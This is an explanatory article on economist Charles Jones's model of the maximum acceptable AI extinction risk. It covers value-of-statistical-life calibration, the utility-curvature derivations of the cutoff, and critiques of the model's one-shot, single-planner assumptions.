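# AI growth or extinction as a single gamble: how the maximum acceptable risk is calculated

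## The choice between ordinary growth and a gamble on AI

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), the maximum acceptable risk is the highest probability of human extinction at which a society would still do better to adopt an advanced AI than to go without it. Charles I. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, set up the calculation in 2023. He imagined an AI that would either push economic growth far above its usual rate or kill everyone. The maximum acceptable risk, or cutoff, depends on how one values survival, extra consumption and the future.

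Economists and AI researchers had argued for each half of the gamble separately. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the standard account attributes this growth to people finding new ideas. Machines that also found ideas could speed up growth because, as Jones points out in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), a program can run in a million copies at once. The danger is that people might build something more intelligent than themselves with different goals. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats the choice as a single gamble because the benefit and the danger are correlated, with an AI able to transform living standards also being the kind most likely to threaten human survival.

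### The decision rule

A society that refuses the gamble stays on the status quo path. Consumption per person goes on growing at 2% a year, and AI adds no risk of extinction. Call the total welfare of that future U0. A society that accepts faces a probability δ (delta), the extinction risk, that everyone dies. With probability 1 − δ everyone survives, and consumption grows at, say, 10% a year. Call the welfare of that future U_ai. If extinction has a welfare of zero, accepting is worth

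(1 − δ) × U_ai + δ × 0 = (1 − δ)U_ai,

and the society should accept when

(1 − δ)U_ai > U0.

In an invented example, the ordinary future is worth 100 and the AI future 125. At an extinction risk of 10%, the gamble is worth 112.5, so the society accepts it. At 30%, the gamble is worth 87.5, so the society refuses. The two options are equal at 20%, which is the cutoff, written δ*. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two welfare numbers and would not change if both doubled, but the ratio is hard to find.

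A society that refuses the gamble still grows. At 2% a year, its consumption per person more than doubles in forty years, while at the 10% a year it would get if the gamble succeeded, consumption rises about 55-fold. A society that gambles therefore risks all of an already good future to gain the difference between that future and a much richer one.

Assigning extinction a utility of zero is mostly a bookkeeping convention rather than a strong moral claim, and it comes from the economics of individual risk. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, Rosen (1988) considers a person who either survives, with probability p, and gets a utility that depends on consumption, or dies and gets a constant utility M. Subtracting M from both utilities does not change how the person ranks gambles. Death then has a utility of zero, and the value of the gamble is p times the adjusted utility of being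 alive. Replacing p with 1 − δ, and the one person with all of humanity, gives Jones's rule.

After the subtraction, U0 and U_ai measure how much better it is to be alive than dead, so income statistics alone are not enough to calculate them. The calculation also requires an estimate of the value of a year of life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying.

### What goes into the welfare numbers

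The rule relies on expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss between something worth 10 and nothing therefore counts the same as a certain 5. If the planner thinks the extinction risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the calculation can use the average, 6%, provided the payoff from successful AI growth is the same in both cases. Using the average would not work if the society could find out which figure was right before deciding whether to gamble.

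The planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by maximising expected total utility. For each year, the planner multiplies the number of people alive by flow utility, the wellbeing one person gets from a year of life at a given level of consumption. Two people with 3 units of wellbeing each count the same as one person with 6. The planner is also indifferent between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would find the second much worse, and says that using their view in the calculation could produce lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

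Adding up wellbeing over time requires discounting, or giving future years less weight than the present one. At a rate of 2% a year, a unit of wellbeing 35 years from now counts for about half a unit today. Pure time preference, the planner's bias towards the present, raises Jones's discount rate. The death rate also raises it, because people who may not live to see a future year give it less weight. Rosen gives the same reason in the case of one person. The birth rate lowers the discount rate, because new people will be there to enjoy future years. In Jones's baseline, time preference minus the birth rate is 1% and the death rate is 1%, so the effective discount rate is 2%.

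Utility rises with consumption, but by less and less, because an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. A curvature parameter, γ (gamma), describes how quickly the added utility shrinks. A society whose consumption has risen 55-fold is therefore far less than 55 times better off, and U_ai exceeds U0 by much less than one would expect from the growth rates. Discounting shrinks the gap further, since the largest gains in consumption come late.

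### What the setup leaves out

Jones got a rule this short by assuming a good deal:

- Society decides once. It cannot wait ten years and look at the question again.
- One decision-maker chooses for everyone, and the choice holds. After a refusal, nobody builds the AI anyway.
- The entire extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Whoever survives that moment faces no further danger from AI.
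- Acceptance leads either to permanently faster growth or to the death of everyone. There is no disappointing AI, no disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and no future in which people live on without control over their affairs.
- Nobody can stop later.

Because the risk comes all at once, the last assumption makes no difference to the result. An off switch helps people who have survived part of a danger avoid the rest, but here the survivors face no further danger. How well the rule fits a real decision therefore depends largely on whether the danger would come all at once.

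In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the choice of whether to develop AI "The Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who led the making of the first atomic bomb. The comparison suits a case where one authority decides whether to switch on a finished system that could escape human control soon afterward. It suits that case best when no good way of making the system safer remains. Jones himself writes that safety research may lower the risk, that delay may be worthwhile while it does, and that calculations like his apply once the risk will fall no further.

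The rule can also be applied to a longer programme if society has committed itself to running the programme to the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard, the chance each month that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total probability of about 11%, which such a society could use as its δ with little loss of accuracy. The error would grow over decades, because a catastrophe in the thirtieth year would come after nearly thirty years of faster growth.

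AI companies develop their models without any such commitment, releasing them one after another with the option to stop in between. Gan therefore divides the danger into two kinds, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts but not the state hazard, and safety research during the pause can make every later step less dangerous. A single δ cannot represent the separate hazards or the effects of a pause. Using one could also lead to the wrong decision, since a society might sensibly take the first step of a sequence that it would refuse as a package. Gan also defines catastrophe differently, as an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill anyone. Fitting this into the one-shot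 gamble would require assuming that life after such a loss is worth nothing.

The assumption of a single decision-maker is at least as doubtful. The blogger harsimony, who reworked Jones's model on the forum LessWrong, calls collective choice about AI "a big if". A country with a competitor close behind cannot secure U0 by refusing the gamble. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgments Gan uses, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer halted. On that estimate, a country that refused alone would stay on the status quo path for about a year before someone else took the gamble. For a company, the problem is on the other side of the inequality, in the value of the gamble. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI labs do not factor the risks they impose on everybody else into their decisions. A lab could therefore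 find the gamble worth taking without establishing whether a planner, who counts those risks, should take it.

The rule therefore has a narrower use than its form suggests. A society could use it to judge whether a given benefit would justify a given risk if the choice really were all or nothing, but labs and governments can't use it to decide what to do in the near term.

### Where the calculation came from

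Jones had worked on the value of life for years before he turned to AI. His work built on research, including Rosen's paper, into what people will give up for a better chance of survival. In 2007 Robert Hall and Jones used that approach to explain the rise in health spending. They argued that as people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to more consumption.

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) applied the same reasoning to technologies that can kill. In a 2010 draft of the paper, he describes a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which nearly every new idea raises consumption but a very few cause mass death, and asks whether a society that is already rich should go on playing. He illustrates diminishing returns with a person who already has sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and who would gain less from having it at breakfast too than from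 living more days. In the draft's simplest model, each generation chooses its growth rate from a continuous range and accepts the death rate that goes with it, whereas the AI gamble offers one fixed prize at one fixed chance of death.

According to SIEPR, Jones's work on AI began with some rough arithmetic he did out of curiosity, and the results surprised him. He presented the work on 26 May 2023 at Markus' Academy, an online lecture series run from Princeton. He
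 completed a draft dated 12 September, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in November, before peer review. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024.

### One paper, two models

Since the lecture, the paper has contained two separate models that are easy to confuse. In the first, society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a growth rate g and carries an extinction risk δ, so after T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the probability of survival has fallen to e^(−δT). With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, ten years of use would multiply consumption by about 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival; twenty years would give a factor of 7.4 and an 82% chance. The best T is the point at which one more year of growth no longer makes up for one more year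 of risk. Although T is measured in years, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive immediately and that survivors consume the same amount forever after, which is why Jones also describes T as the intensity of use.

The second model, the accept-or-refuse gamble set out above, differs from the first in three ways. Growth takes time, so the discount rate affects the answer instead of cancelling out. AI may also lower ordinary death rates. Finally, Jones doesn't have to assume how dangerous AI is. The first model needs an annual risk as an input, and he describes the values he tries as "completely made up". In the second, he solves for the risk at which the planner would be indifferent, which readers can compare with their own estimates.

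He writes δ in both models, but in the first it is the risk per year of use, and in the second it is the whole risk, taken once. The extinction probability from the first model is a risk the planner would choose to run, while the one from the second is the highest risk the planner would accept for a prize of fixed size. In the first model, the planner stops when the next year is no longer worth its risk, and by then the earlier years have normally left a net gain. At the cutoff in the second model, there is no net gain, because taking the gamble is exactly as good as refusing it.

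## Putting a number on the value of staying alive

To use the decision rule, a planner has to know how much better it is to be alive than dead. Economists can usually ignore this question because the choices they study don't affect whether people live. A person choosing between two jobs will be alive in either, and adding 50 to the utility of both doesn't change which is better. In the AI gamble, however, everyone may die, and Jones gives that outcome a utility of zero.

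In the invented example from the previous section, the ordinary future was worth 100, the AI future 125, and the cutoff was 20%. Suppose both futures are worth 100 more, while extinction stays at zero. The gain from AI is still 25, but society now has twice as much to lose, so the cutoff falls to about 11%. Setting extinction at zero is only a convention, but the cutoff depends on how much better survival is than extinction.

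### Why the utility function needs a constant

Jones uses a utility function that is standard in macroeconomics, with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1,

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is a person's consumption in a year, log is the natural logarithm, γ is the curvature and ū ("u-bar") is the life constant. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the wellbeing a person gets from a little extra consumption, and for this function it equals c^(−γ). When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The life constant has no effect on marginal utility, so economists studying how much people save can leave it out.

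Leaving the constant ū out of the AI gamble would give an absurd result when γ is above 1, because people would prefer death to life at any finite level of consumption and the planner would welcome extinction. With γ = 2, for example, utility would be −1/c. If today's average US consumption counts as 1, an average American would get −1 a year, someone ten times richer would get −0.1, and someone with infinite consumption would get 0, the same as a dead person. Adding ū raises the whole curve so that life is worth more than death. When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit of utility, because the other term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows.

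### Measuring a year of life in consumption

Nobody can observe whether a year of life gives 6 units of wellbeing or 600. People do give up money for safety, however, so Jones converts wellbeing into consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The numerator, u(c), is the wellbeing from one year of being alive. Dividing it by u′(c), the wellbeing from one more dollar, gives a value in dollars. Dividing again by c expresses that value as a multiple of the person's annual consumption. If v is 6, a year of life is worth six times what the person consumes in a year.

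A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it. This is because the conversion to dollars uses the value of the last dollar, which buys the least important things, while u(c) also includes the benefit of the first dollars, which buy food and shelter. Jones compares this extra benefit to consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. If utility were equal to consumption, every dollar would be equally valuable and v would be 1.

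Putting the utility function into the definition gives

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is not 1,

and v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1. An estimate of v at today's consumption is therefore enough to find ū. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. Dividing by 40 gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is 6.25, which he rounds to 6. With today's consumption set to 1, the formula becomes ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1), or simply ū = 6 in the logarithmic case.

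| Curvature, γ | Life constant, ū | Utility today | Utility at ten times today's consumption | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 8.3 | none |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

Jones chose the constant in each row so that utility today is 6. The rows differ in how much utility is left to gain. At γ = 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide.

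### How economists measure the value of a statistical life

Despite its name, the VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in the risk of death. The U.S. Coast Guard, in guidance for its economists, gives the example of people who will each pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $13.2 million to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $13.2 million. The guidance warns that this is not the value of any specific person's life. Advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explain in EPA (2022) that a "statistical life" is the sum of many small reductions in risk. If the average risk of death fell by one in a million across a population of 310 million, the reductions would add up to 310 statistical lives, but the people saved could not be identified.

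Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates, try to allow for other differences between the jobs and the workers, and treat the remaining difference in pay as compensation for danger. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death paid $1,000 a year more than an otherwise identical one, the implied VSL would be $10 million. Other researchers ask people in surveys what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, a method called contingent valuation. Wage studies use real choices, but the estimates can be wrong if workers misjudge the dangers or if risky jobs are unpleasant in ways the researchers have missed. Surveys avoid those problems, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

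EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fits a statistical distribution to the list and uses its mean, $10.7 million. The standard deviation is $7.2 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA acknowledges that many of them may contain considerable measurement error and reflect outdated preferences.

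Other departments use higher figures. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) value as $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's value rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 because of inflation and growth in real incomes, according to the table that accompanies its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Jones's round figure of $10 million is near the lower end of the values departments now use, but well within the range of research estimates.

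### What changes the figure of six

Calculating v takes a few simple divisions, and each involves a choice. In his 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones tries VSLs from $5 million to $15 million. He also uses a newer figure for consumption per person, $56,000 in 2023, and gives average GDP per person as about $85,000. The table below shows v calculated from these numbers and those from HHS.

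| Inputs | Value of a year of life | v |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline: $10 million, 40 years, consumption of $40,000 | $250,000 | 6.3 |
| VSL of $5 million | $125,000 | 3.1 |
| VSL of $15 million | $375,000 | 9.4 |
| Consumption of $56,000 | $250,000 | 4.5 |
| GDP per person of $85,000 in place of consumption | $250,000 | 2.9 |
| The 40 years discounted at 1% a year | $303,000 | 7.6 |
| The 40 years discounted at 2% a year | $363,000 | 9.1 |
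| HHS central VSL, 40.7 years, consumption of $56,000 | $346,000 | 6.2 |
| The same, with the years discounted at 3% | $611,000 | 10.9 |

Dividing by GDP instead of consumption halves v, but it doesn't fit the model, because the c in the utility function is consumption and GDP also includes investment, which nobody consumes this year. The result measures something slightly different and shouldn't be put into Jones's formula.

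Discounting is harder to dismiss, because dividing by 40 gives a year of life at age 79 the same weight as the coming year, while Jones's planner gives future years less weight. If the 40-year-old discounts at 2% a year, the 40 years count as (1 − e^(−0.02 × 40))/0.02 ≈ 27.5 full years. A total of $10 million then makes each full year worth about $363,000, which raises v to about 9. But 2% is the planner's effective rate, which already allows for births and deaths, and a single person's time preference may be lower. Jones also ignores income growth, which would make the person better off in later years. Allowing for 2% growth, without discounting, would lower v only slightly at γ = 2, from 6.25 to about 5.9.

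Government economists disagree about whether to divide a VSL into years. HHS does it routinely and discounts the years, as Kearsley explains. EPA recommends against it because the method assumes every year of life has the same value, which some studies contradict. Under that assumption, at $250,000 a year without discounting, a child with 70 years left would have a VSL of $17.5 million and an old person with eight years left a VSL of $2 million. Evidence on how the VSL changes with age is mixed, and agencies generally use one figure for everyone. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried a VSL for children of twice the adult figure, but withdrew it in a Federal Register notice (2026), partly because the evidence came from only a handful of surveys.

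Updating Jones's inputs makes little difference, because the VSL and consumption have both risen. The HHS central figure and the newer consumption figure give 6.2, or slightly less with consumption in 2025 prices. Six is therefore a reasonable central value for the United States if one accepts undiscounted division, but values from 3 to 11 are defensible. Higher values make the planner more cautious, because there is more to lose.

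All these figures are American, but the gamble would affect the whole world. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, note that VSL estimates depend on income and call for more research in low- and middle-income countries. Jones's formula could supply values for poorer people, but those values look doubtful. At γ = 2, someone with half the average US consumption has a v of 2.5, and the dollar value of a year of that person's life is about four-fifths lower than the average American's. If the value were proportional to income, as HHS assumes when it projects VSLs into the future, it would be half the average American's.

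At a quarter of US consumption, v is 0.75. Jones cites Rosen's point that v should arguably never be below 1, since people would give up all their consumption for the chance to have it. Below a seventh of US consumption, or about $5,700 a year in Jones's numbers, v is negative, and the formula implies that people would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living. Jones concludes only that poor people would be more willing to gamble their lives for higher living standards. That may be true, but a function fitted to the average American is weak evidence for it.

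### From small risks to human extinction

The size of the risk is also far outside the range of the data. A VSL describes what people pay to avoid risks of perhaps 1 in 100,000, and an extinction risk of 10% is ten thousand times larger.

Multiplying the value of a life by the risk of death gives implausible answers when the risk is large. Jones multiplies $10 million by 1% and finds that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He regards this as a payment for the rest of a person's life, which makes it plausible. By the same method, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, and many people could never raise that much. Someone who has given up most of their money also values each remaining dollar more, so the amount they would pay per percentage point of risk can't stay the same.

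In the AI gamble, people accept danger in return for more consumption, and the rate of exchange changes in the opposite direction because each additional dollar of compensation is worth less than the one before. Jones's utility function specifies how much less, which extends the evidence from small risks to large ones. The table gives the smallest permanent rise in consumption that would make an average American accept a single, immediate risk of death, when v is 6 and consumption doesn't otherwise grow.

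| Risk of death | Multiplying the risk by v | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | no rise is enough |

At a risk of 1%, the choice of γ hardly changes how much extra consumption a person would require to accept the gamble. At 10%, depending on γ, a person might accept if consumption nearly doubled, require it to triple, or refuse any amount. These three people have the same VSL and would behave almost identically in a wage study, so measuring the VSL more accurately would not reveal which of them is typical. That has to be determined from other evidence about γ, or assumed.

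The risks in wage studies also differ in kind from an extinction risk from AI. EPA warns that using a VSL from ordinary risks to value catastrophic ones may introduce bias, as may moving between voluntary and involuntary risks or between controllable and uncontrollable ones. A roofer chooses the job, is paid for the danger and can reduce it by working carefully. Most people facing an extinction risk from AI would have none of these advantages. Research generally finds that choice and control affect how much people value safety, but EPA reports no consensus on the direction or size of the effect, so there is no accepted correction.

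The extra pay a roofer accepts for risking his own life also reflects his expectation that his children and his town would survive him. Jones's planner adds nothing for the loss of everyone at once.

A defender of the calculation can reply that some step of this kind is unavoidable. There is no market from which to infer the value people place on avoiding extinction. Researchers could ask people directly, but respondents would have no experience to draw on. A government that declines to choose a number will still allow the AI or forbid it, and either decision implies an upper or lower bound on the value it places on survival relative to the benefits.

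A recent change at the EPA shows why it is hard to do without a number. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) observes that those effects then had, in practice, no monetary value in the analysis behind the decision. According to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, the agency told critics that it was not ignoring the effects. But the costs to industry still had a dollar value, so a reader comparing the two sides could easily assume that the health effects were worth nothing.

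The Covid-19 pandemic offers a partial check, since it exposed whole societies to a much larger risk than those in wage studies. Early in the pandemic, Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow assumed a death rate of 0.44% and calculated that society would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid those deaths. In his 2025 paper, Jones compares this with the actual loss in the United States, which was nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The gap does not refute the calculation, because the cutbacks gave only partial protection and, as Jones says, there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. The response does show that people will make large collective sacrifices to avoid a risk of less than 1%, as one would expect if they place a high value on life, but it does not test what they would sacrifice to avoid a risk of 10%.

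The reply therefore justifies making the calculation, but it supports some results better than others. For a risk of about 1%, the result depends mostly on the VSL and changes little with the choice of γ. For a risk of 10% or more, the result depends mainly on γ, so the VSL supports it much less than its use by government departments might suggest. A better estimate of γ also can't establish how much worse extinction is than the separate deaths of the same people, because γ describes only how one person values more consumption.

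## Deriving the maximum acceptable risk

A society should accept the gamble when (1 − δ)U_ai is greater than U0. At the cutoff the two sides are equal, which means that

δ* = 1 − U0/U_ai.

Jones calculates the two welfare totals for a society whose consumption grows every year, which takes some calculus. A version without growth takes only arithmetic and shows most of the factors that determine the maximum acceptable risk.

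### A gamble without growth

Suppose consumption per person stays at today's level, c0, forever if society refuses the gamble. If society accepts and survives, consumption immediately rises to λ (lambda) times today's level and stays there. This is a simplified version of Jones's model for teaching. It favours the gamble because it leaves out the ordinary growth a society gets without gambling and delivers the whole benefit of AI on the first day.

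On either path, every year is now like the one before. Total welfare is therefore one person's utility in one year, multiplied by the population and by a number that adds up the discounted years. These multipliers are the same on both paths, so they cancel:

δ* = 1 − u(c0)/u(λc0).

With today's consumption set to 1 and v equal to 6, a tenfold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 8.30 with logarithmic utility, 6.9 at γ = 2 and 6.495 at γ = 3. The maximum acceptable risks are therefore 1 − 6/8.30 = 27.7%, 1 − 6/6.9 = 13.0% and 1 − 6/6.495 = 7.6%, respectively.

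The formula is easier to interpret with G standing for the gain in utility:

δ* = G/(v + G),

where G = log λ when γ is 1, and G = (1 − λ^(1−γ))/(γ−1) otherwise. At this level of risk, the chance of survival times the gain, (1 − δ)G, equals the chance of extinction times what people already had, δv.

### A rule for small gains

Now suppose AI would raise consumption by only a small fraction, x. Marginal utility is 1 at today's consumption, so utility rises by about x for any γ. The cutoff is then about x/(v + x), and if x is small compared with v, this is close to

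δ* ≈ x/v.

The maximum acceptable risk is roughly the percentage gain in consumption divided by v, the value of a year of life. With v = 6, a permanent 1% rise in consumption justifies a risk of about one in 600. This rule doesn't require an estimate of γ, and the table compares it with the exact cutoffs.

| Permanent change in consumption | Small-gain rule, x/v | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
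| 1% higher | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 10% higher | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Twice as high | 17% | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times as high | 150% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| A hundred times as high | 1,650% | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | no limit | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The rule works well for a 10% gain in consumption but poorly for a doubling. For a tenfold rise, it gives a maximum acceptable risk of 150%, which is impossible. The rule is inaccurate for large gains because v rises with consumption. Richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another 1% of consumption. At γ = 2, v is 6 today, 13 at twice today's consumption and 69 at ten times. In the logarithmic case, v rises only to 6.7 at twice today's consumption and 8.3 at ten times.

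A tenfold rise in consumption can be divided into many small rises, and the rule holds for each of them with the value of v at that point. If the steps are small enough, their risks combine to exactly the cutoff in the table. At γ = 3, v reaches about 650 by the time consumption has risen tenfold, so the later steps justify almost no risk.

Jones uses the same rule in his other model, where the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Another year is worthwhile if the annual risk times v is no greater than the year's growth. With 10% growth and v at 6, the highest acceptable risk for the first year is 10%/6, or about 1.7%, so his planner starts the AI at an annual risk of 1% but never at 2%.

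### Adding growth

In the accept-or-refuse model, consumption grows on both paths. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each moment, from today into the infinite future:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt.

Here t is time in years, ρ (rho) is pure time preference and N(t) is the population. If the birth rate is b and the death rate is m, a population that starts at N0 will have grown to N0 e^((b−m)t) after t years. Multiplying this by the discount term gives N0 e^(−rt), where

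r = ρ − b + m

is the effective discount rate.

Consumption per person grows at a constant rate g, so it reaches e^(gt) after t years if today's consumption is 1. For γ above 1, the utility function then becomes

u(c(t)) = ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt)/(γ−1).

The life constant ū is the upper limit of utility, and the term after the minus sign is the gap between current utility and that limit. Growth shrinks this gap at a rate of (γ−1)g. At γ = 2 and 2% growth, the gap halves about every 35 years.

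A quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate a adds up to 1/a over an infinite future. Discounting alone shrinks the weight on ū, at the rate r, so that part adds up to ū/r. Discounting and growth together shrink the remaining distance, at the rate r + (γ−1)g. Total welfare is therefore

U = N0 × [ū/r − 1/((γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g))].

The total is finite only if r is above zero, which Jones assumes. If population growth exceeded the rate of time preference, r would be negative and both paths would have infinite welfare, so their ratio would be undefined. When γ is above 1 and consumption isn't shrinking, a positive r is enough. When γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and r must also be greater than (1−γ)g. For example, at γ = 0.5 and r = 2%, welfare is finite with 2% growth but infinite with 10% growth, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get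 the faster growth.

The formula still contains ū, which equals v + 1/(γ−1) when today's consumption is 1. After this substitution, the total simplifies to

U = (N0/r) × (v + B), with B = g/(r + (γ−1)g).

The sum v + B is average utility over the whole future, with earlier years weighted more heavily. Utility today is v, and B is the amount that growth adds to it, which one could call the growth bonus. Putting both paths into the cutoff formula gives

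δ* = 1 − (v + B0)/(v + B_ai) = (B_ai − B0)/(v + B_ai),

where B0 is the bonus from ordinary growth and B_ai the bonus from AI growth. Jones writes the result in a longer form that also lets AI lower the death rate. In that case r differs between the paths, and the ratio (v + B0)/(v + B_ai) gains an extra factor, the effective discount rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

With γ = 2, an effective discount rate of 2%, and growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it, the growth bonus is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5 without AI and 0.10/0.12 = 0.833 with it. Average utility is 6.5 without AI and 6.833 with it, so the maximum acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/6.833, or 4.9%, as in Jones's paper.

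These averages also connect the model to the version without growth. At γ = 2, steady growth at rate g is worth as much as an immediate, permanent rise in consumption by a factor of 1 + g/r. Ordinary growth is therefore worth as much as doubling everyone's consumption today, and AI growth as much as multiplying it by six. A rise from today's consumption to six times that level would justify a risk of 12.2%, but a rise from twice to six times today's level justifies only 4.9%, because ordinary growth already provides the first doubling, which is worth more than the rest of the rise.

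This derivation follows the 2023 version of the paper. In a later version, Jones lets the planner discount future generations at a different rate than people use for their own futures. A single r can't represent both rates, so the formula changes.

### Why the number of people cancels

The population today, N0, multiplies both U0 and U_ai, so it has no effect on the cutoff. Extinction in a world of 8 billion people would kill twice as many as in a world of 4 billion, but successful AI would also make twice as many people richer. Markus' Academy (2023) makes the same point about Jones's other model in its summary of his lecture.

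Only the starting population cancels. Birth and death rates remain in the formula because they are part of r, and an AI that changed either rate would change the cutoff.

Population size would also matter to a planner who thought extinction was worse than the deaths of everyone alive and the loss of their descendants' wellbeing. If this planner adds a fixed loss L for the end of human history, the cutoff becomes (U_ai − U0)/(U_ai + L). Jones's formula is the case where L = 0, and if L were as large as U_ai, the cutoff would be half of his. A larger population raises U0 and U_ai but not L, so L counts for relatively less.

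### When consumption becomes infinite

Some economists have studied models in which AI leads to a singularity, with growth accelerating until consumption is infinite. Jones treats the extreme case in which this happens at once. As g goes to infinity, the growth bonus B approaches 1/(γ−1), so for γ above 1 even this AI has finite value. The cutoff becomes

δ* = [1/(1 + (γ−1)v)] × [r/(r + (γ−1)g0)],

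where g0 is the ordinary growth rate.

The cutoff can never exceed 1/(1 + (γ−1)v), however much consumption grows. This limit is 1/7, or 14.3%, at γ = 2 and 1/13, or 7.7%, at γ = 3. At γ = 2, utility today is 6 and can never be more than 7, so a gamble on infinite consumption risks six units of utility to gain at most one. In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives the intuition that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years of life to enjoy what they already have.

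Ordinary growth lowers the cutoff further because society would have received part of the gain anyway. It leaves a fraction r/(r + (γ−1)g0) of the distance to the upper limit uncovered, on average over the discounted future. In Jones's baseline, this fraction is one-half at γ = 2 and one-third at γ = 3, so the cutoffs for a singularity are 1/14 (7.1%) and 1/39 (2.6%).

Jones told SIEPR that 10% annual growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is roughly true after several decades of such growth if γ is 2 or more, because people would then be close to the upper limit of utility. It is less accurate for the gamble as a whole, because consumption takes 23 years to rise tenfold at that rate and the planner gives less weight to later gains. At γ = 2, 10% growth gives two-thirds of the extra utility of a singularity, and the cutoff is 4.9% instead of 7.1%.

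The ceiling also applies when the risk is spread over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an extinction hazard that can persist, and finds that faster growth is worth much less when curvature is above 1, because utility is then bounded however large consumption becomes. The gains from abundance are therefore less likely to make up for the loss of the future.

The ceiling depends on ū staying fixed. A summary of Jones's paper for non-economists cites an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise ū. Someone with infinite wealth today could probably live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because today's shops and hospitals offer things that no one could buy then. In the version without growth, at γ = 2, an AI that raised ū from 7 to 8 would raise the ceiling on the cutoff from 14.3% to 25%. The effect would be smaller if ordinary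 research would eventually have invented the same products. The objection is hard to settle because the evidence for ū comes from what people pay for safety at today's consumption, with today's products, and doesn't directly show how good life could be with future ones.

### The exact logarithmic case

Jones's derivation assumes that γ is above 1, and he approximates log utility by setting γ to 1.01. The exact case is simpler. The logarithm of e^(gt) is gt, so utility after t years is v + gt, and it rises by the same amount every year without ever levelling off. Adding up the constant part gives v/r. Adding up the rising part gives g/r², because t e^(−rt) adds up to 1/r² over an infinite future. Hence

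U = N0 × (v/r + g/r²),

and the cutoff is

δ* = (g_ai − g0)/(vr + g_ai).

With Jones's numbers, the maximum acceptable risk is 0.08/0.22, or 36.4%, slightly above the 35.0% he reports for γ = 1.01. Average utility is 7 on the status quo path and 11 with AI. In the logarithmic case, 10% growth forever is worth as much to the planner as an immediate 148-fold rise in consumption, compared with a sixfold rise at γ = 2.

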